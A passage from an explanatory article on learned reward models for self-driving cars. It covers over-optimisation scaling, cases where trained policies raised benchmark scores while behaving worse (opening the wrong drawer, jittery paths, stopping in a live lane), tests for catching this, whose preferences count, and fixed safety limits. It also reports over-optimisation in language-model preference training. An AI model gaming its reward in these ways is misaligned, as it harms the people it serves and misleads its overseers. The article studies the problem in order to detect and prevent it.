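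Best-of-n selection has d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 corresponds to picking the best of about 150 proposals. A car that chooses among 100 of its own plans, as in one of TrajHF's tests, is at d = 1.9. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even if the policy never changes, but nobody has measured α and β for driving, so we don't know whether 100 plans are too many.

Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. That threshold may not apply to driving, where a reward may have only four features. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a driving team can't use their results to calculate how many comparisons it needs. In their experiments, penalizing divergence from the starting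 policy acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of people's. The problem also appeared in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained language models on scores from written criteria. In one run, the independent score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72 per cent.

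The rise and fall does not always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. This reward still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that the policy can learn.

### Better scores with worse behaviour

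In driving, the closest match to Gao's curve is the *Gen-Drive* result, where the nuPlan score rose for 1,000 training steps and then fell. In other work, the main measure of success kept improving while a particular fault became more common, which is harder to notice.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. It then tested the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the paper's results table.

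| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer ranked a success above a failure 85 per cent of the time overall, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance. The average hid this weakness because other failures were about five times as common and much easier to recognise. For the last row, software redrew the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress.

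*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in driving. It compared imitation-trained planners with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, mostly with the PDM score or a close variant as the reward.

| Planner | PDM score | Lane-keeping score | Heading jitter, radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
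| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The first three planners improved their PDM scores but kept to their lanes less well and planned more jittery paths. (DiffusionDrive's second version may also differ from its first in other ways.) NoRD improved on all three measures, perhaps because it started from a much lower score.

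Part of the explanation is that the benchmark scores the motion produced when a simulated controller follows and smooths the plan, not the plan itself. The PDM score also gives no weight to driving in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that differed mainly in which side of the road they used. The wrong-way paths ran an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the scores were practically identical. These results concern a written formula, so they show what optimisation does to an incomplete score, not how well a reward learned from people would withstand optimisation.

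Training that improves individual plans can also make the car drive worse. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) trained a released driving model with a reward for each planned trajectory, and its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2 to 62.6 per cent. A small offset in one plan does little harm, but the car repeats it every time it replans. When the reward also accounted for the car's state after it carried out the plan, the success rate was 84.8 per cent. It reached 95.2 per cent when the model first learned by imitation from driving in the target setting.

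Teams can close some loopholes in a reward before training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two in Waymo's Rater Feedback Score. The score checks a path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path can stray between those times. It also counts only the best match among the rated paths, so a policy can specialise in whichever is easiest to copy. The paper's training reward instead checks the path every second and averages over the rated paths, giving more weight to those that raters scored highly. The final test still uses Waymo's original score.

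### A car that stops in its lane

Suppose raters compare clips of a car following traffic at about 12 metres per second, and no clip shows a stationary car. They always choose the clip with the wider gap to the vehicle ahead because it looks safer. A reward model that gives 0.1 points per second for each metre of gap would predict nearly all their choices, including those held out for testing.

Suppose the learned reward is the average gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres, over ten seconds. A car that follows at 30 metres scores 30. If it brakes to a stop at 3 m/s² while the vehicle ahead drives on, the gap grows to 126 metres and the car scores about 69. The model rewards the gap itself rather than the safety the raters had in mind, so its highest-scoring policy is to stop in a live lane, where the next driver may run into the car.

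The usual penalty for straying from the reference policy slows this but doesn't prevent it. If the reference policy stops needlessly on 1 per cent of such drives, the best policy stops needlessly on about 34 per cent with β = 10 and about 96 per cent with β = 5.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar mistake in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right, so programs learned to run right rather than get the coin. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which an early version of a traffic model did well on its speed measure by making most of the simulated drivers stall. The researchers therefore also report how many drivers are barely moving and how the average speed compares with recorded traffic.

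### Five tests, starting with the cheapest

The team can run these tests in order and repair the reward as soon as one fails.

| Test | Result for the gap reward |
|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons, by scenario type | Passes, unless some clips show a needless stop |
| Ranking and risk checks | Fails, because a parked car outscores a completed trip |
| Distance from another reward | Depends on whether the sample includes stationary cars |
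| Closed-loop driving | Fails, because the car doesn't arrive |
| New human comparisons | Fails, if the clips show that the road ahead is clear |

*Held-out comparisons* show where the model disagrees with raters about familiar driving. The team should calculate accuracy separately for situations such as cyclists, junctions and roadworks, since an average can hide a weakness like Robometer's. It should also hold out whole drives, because a pair that shares a clip with the training data is an easier test. Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model will match raters on kinds of driving missing from the clips.

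Luo and colleagues propose a way to predict whether training will make an unwanted outcome more common. An engineer runs the starting policy, sorts the runs by outcome and compares the average reward for each outcome. An unwanted outcome should become more common if its average reward is higher than that of the runs it could replace. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies. For the gap reward, a few needless stops in the sample would be enough to reveal the problem, but engineers can't use the rule to predict an outcome that the starting policy never produces.

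*Ranking and risk checks* use drives that an engineer constructs. The gap reward would rank a parked car above one that crashes, so it passes the test that most of the hand-written rewards failed. But it also ranks the parked car above a completed trip, which is clearly wrong on an open road. This check takes minutes if the reward uses a few features, but a reward that uses camera images needs realistic pictures of the parked car and the crash.

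The risk check is much harder for a learned reward to pass. Suppose the reward gives 5 points per kilometre of good driving, 0 for staying parked and −8 for a crash. Under Knox and colleagues' method, driving scores the same as parking if the car crashes once every 8/5 = 1.6 km. To move that break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the crash penalty would have to be 5 million points.

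Comparisons can't establish a penalty that large, because under the Bradley–Terry model raters prefer a clip just 20 points worse about once in 500 million answers. The ranking check can therefore show that a learned reward penalizes crashes, but a team has to set the acceptable risk another way.

*Distance measures* compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first removes differences that come from safe reward shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of driving steps, and the distance is

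D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives about 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards give 1. The scale of the rewards has no effect on the distance.

EPIC compares the learned reward with a second reward, and nobody has the true one for real driving. The evaluator must also choose which driving steps to sample, called the coverage distribution, and this choice can reverse the result. Tien and colleagues found this with robot arms. When they sampled from the data used to fit the rewards, rewards fitted to noisy answers were closer to the true reward than those fitted to clean answers. When they sampled from the motion that training produced, the rewards fitted to noisy answers were further away.

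EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions. Adding a constant to the reward for each step of a drive doesn't change this distance, unless the sample includes steps after the drive has ended. But that constant can determine whether the car earns more reward by ending its drive early. EPIC is more useful for comparing two learned rewards, such as one fitted to passengers' answers and one to cyclists'. A large distance would show that the two groups' answers lead to different rewards, but not which group the car should follow.

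*Closed-loop driving* tests the policy itself, so the team should record quantities the reward leaves out, such as the share of time the car is stationary, how often other vehicles brake hard and progress along the route. But if the simulated driver behind always stops in time, stopping in a live lane will seem inconvenient but not dangerous.

*New human comparisons* test the trained policy directly. Raters who took no part in the earlier labelling watch the old and new policies in the same scenes, without knowing which is which. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The clips must be long enough to show that the road ahead is clear, or a needless stop may look like caution. As in the drawer experiment, the overall result can improve while one fault gets worse, so the team should again break the results down by scenario.

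Developers can also use the new answers to train the next version of the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. A reward model therefore needs retesting after every round, even if the previous version passed.

### One crash in ten million clips

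None of the human tests can measure a good driver's crash rate. If a driver crashes once per million kilometres, about one in ten million 100-metre clips would show a crash. Each clip lasts about 8 seconds at 12 metres per second, so one person would have to watch for about 23,000 hours, or more than 11 working years, to expect to see one crash.

A sample without crashes is weak evidence of a low crash rate unless the sample is very large. A team needs about 3 million kilometres without a crash, or 30 million clips of 100 metres each, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one crash per million kilometres.

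A simulator can avoid most of this driving by starting each run just before a hazard. Suppose a cyclist swerves into the car's path once every 10,000 km and the car hits one swerving cyclist in 100, so there is one such crash per million kilometres. In 10,000 simulated swerves, the team would expect about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the chance that a swerve ends in a crash to within about 20 per cent. Encountering that many swerves on the road would take 100 million kilometres of driving.

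The estimate still depends on how often real cyclists swerve and how realistically the simulated ones do it. It also covers only hazards that somebody thought to simulate.

### Whose preferences count

Testing a learned reward against people's answers shows whether it matches what those people want, but they may not be the people the car affects. A passenger may want to pass a cyclist now, while the cyclist wants more room and the driver behind wants everyone to keep moving. A regulator has to consider the law and the number of injuries across a city. Paid raters may belong to none of these groups, and they don't bear the consequences of their answers.

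Knox and colleagues also list taxi companies, nearby residents and the public as interested parties. They suggest that driving may need many reward functions, or one that takes the region and the people affected as inputs. Neither option determines how much weight each group should get. In an ordinary set of comparisons, an answer from a passenger who would save six seconds counts as much as one from a cyclist who might be knocked down.

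The simplest approach is to pool all the answers and fit one reward. If 60 per cent of raters would wait behind the cyclist and 40 per cent would pass, the fitted reward scores waiting log(60/40) ≈ 0.4 points higher than passing. Raters who all had the same weak preference for waiting would produce the same difference, so the reward cannot distinguish disagreement from near-indifference. A policy that maximises this reward waits every time, however strongly the minority prefers passing.

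A *mixture* fits several rewards and estimates how common each one is:

P(answer) = w₁·P(answer | R₁) + w₂·P(answer | R₂) + …,

where the weights w add up to 1. Bıyık covers a method for learning such mixtures from rankings, and a small example shows why rankings help. Suppose half the raters want to pass the cyclist at once, half want to wait six seconds, and both groups consider waiting three seconds the second-best choice. Every pair of options then splits the raters 50 to 50, exactly as if nobody cared. Full rankings reveal the two groups, because the three-second option always comes in the middle, whereas indifferent raters would put it there only a third of the time. Pairwise answers can also separate the groups if the team records who gave each answer and asks each person several questions.

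A mixture describes the disagreement, but someone still has to decide whether the car should pass or wait according to the larger group's preferences, the current passenger's or a compromise.

Passengers can also choose how to weigh their driving preferences directly. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a single policy that takes weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness as inputs. A fixed core reward covers collisions, lane-keeping and progress. The weights change at random between training drives, so the user can change them later without retraining the policy.

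In the CARLA simulator, putting more weight on speed made the car faster, and putting more on comfort made its movements smoother, as intended (both p < 0.001). But on average, the best version had a driving score of only 42 out of 100 and completed 57 per cent of the route, in a test that ignored traffic lights. The researchers wrote the four style rewards by hand, and the study involved no passengers, so it doesn't show that people would recognise the "comfort" setting as comfortable.

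User-set weights work best for choices that mainly affect the passenger, such as how gently to brake. How aggressively the car drives also affects the cyclist, who can't change the settings. The fixed core reward offers some protection by discouraging collisions, but it doesn't rule them out.

### Ethical judgements from two raters

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used preference learning for collisions that braking can't prevent. They wrote 200 scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The policy decides once whether to keep going, swerve left or swerve right. Two people from a college population, neither formally trained in ethics, compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethical one.

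Mbrice and colleagues then compared the policy's decisions with a rulebook that minimises pedestrian casualties. After training with human feedback, the policy matched the rulebook in 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. Without the feedback, it peaked at 90.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the model learned this preference accurately.

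The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The test set has 40 scenarios, so 42.5 per cent is 17 correct decisions. The other figure can't be a score on the same 40, because 36 correct decisions would give 90.0 per cent and 37 would give 92.5. The policy trained with feedback also did swerve right but never swerved left, although left was the rulebook's answer in half of the scenarios. A failure in training could explain why it avoided only left swerves, but a preference for inaction can't.

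The paper also offers two incompatible explanations. It says the model learned the raters' preferences faithfully, but in describing the training curves it says the reward model overfitted to noise in their answers. Checking the reward model against held-out answers from the same two people would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such check. Mbrice and colleagues do acknowledge that two raters can't represent people in general.

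Even a successful version would count every disagreement with the rulebook as a mistake, although people were asked because the right answer is disputed. Forced choices between victims are also a small part of driving ethics. A car distributes risk far more often through ordinary decisions, such as how fast to drive past parked cars when a child might step out.

### Fixed limits and their exceptions

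Many of these difficulties are reasons to have law and safety set fixed limits and to let preferences decide only what happens within them. Preference comparisons can't establish a suitable crash penalty, and a majority of passengers has no right to accept a danger on a cyclist's behalf. People can also inspect a limit that is written down, which they can't do when it is inside a neural network.

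One way to train a policy like this is to maximise the expected preference reward subject to

E[cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for each limit i,

where cᵢ measures violations and dᵢ is the amount allowed. The algorithm raises the penalty for a violation while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it again afterwards, so nobody has to guess the right weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a method of this kind on the second version of NAVSIM. Adding the rewards and violations into one total before comparing paths drove violations to near zero early on, but it made learning less stable and lowered the final performance.

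A limit like this applies to the average over many drives, so a single drive can still violate it. A stricter system would also check each plan before the car follows it.

The main objection is that somebody has to write the limits too, and a rule that is right on most roads can be wrong in an unusual situation. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. A car that followed the rule exactly would stay behind a cyclist doing 11 mph (5 metres per second), even with a clear view of an empty road. A car that never crossed a solid line would also stay behind a broken-down lorry, which the rule allows it to pass.

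The extended PDM score in NAVSIM's second version has a partial remedy. *CLOVER* (2026) explains that the score doesn't penalise the planner for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording also broke it. This excuses a sensible detour around an obstacle, but it also excuses running a red light if the human also ran it. This exemption works only on recordings, since a car in traffic has no human drive to compare with.

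The objection is a good reason to write limits carefully and decide in advance which takes priority when two conflict. It is a weaker reason to replace them with learned preferences, because raters see few unusual scenes and a reward model is least reliable in those scenes. Legislators and regulators can also publicly debate and change a written rule, whereas the public has no say in the choices of a few anonymous raters.

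Preferences can still help improve the limits. A team can collect the scenes in which a limit rules out the path most raters prefer, and send them to the people responsible for that limit. Some scenes will show that the raters overlooked a danger, and others that the limit needs an exception.
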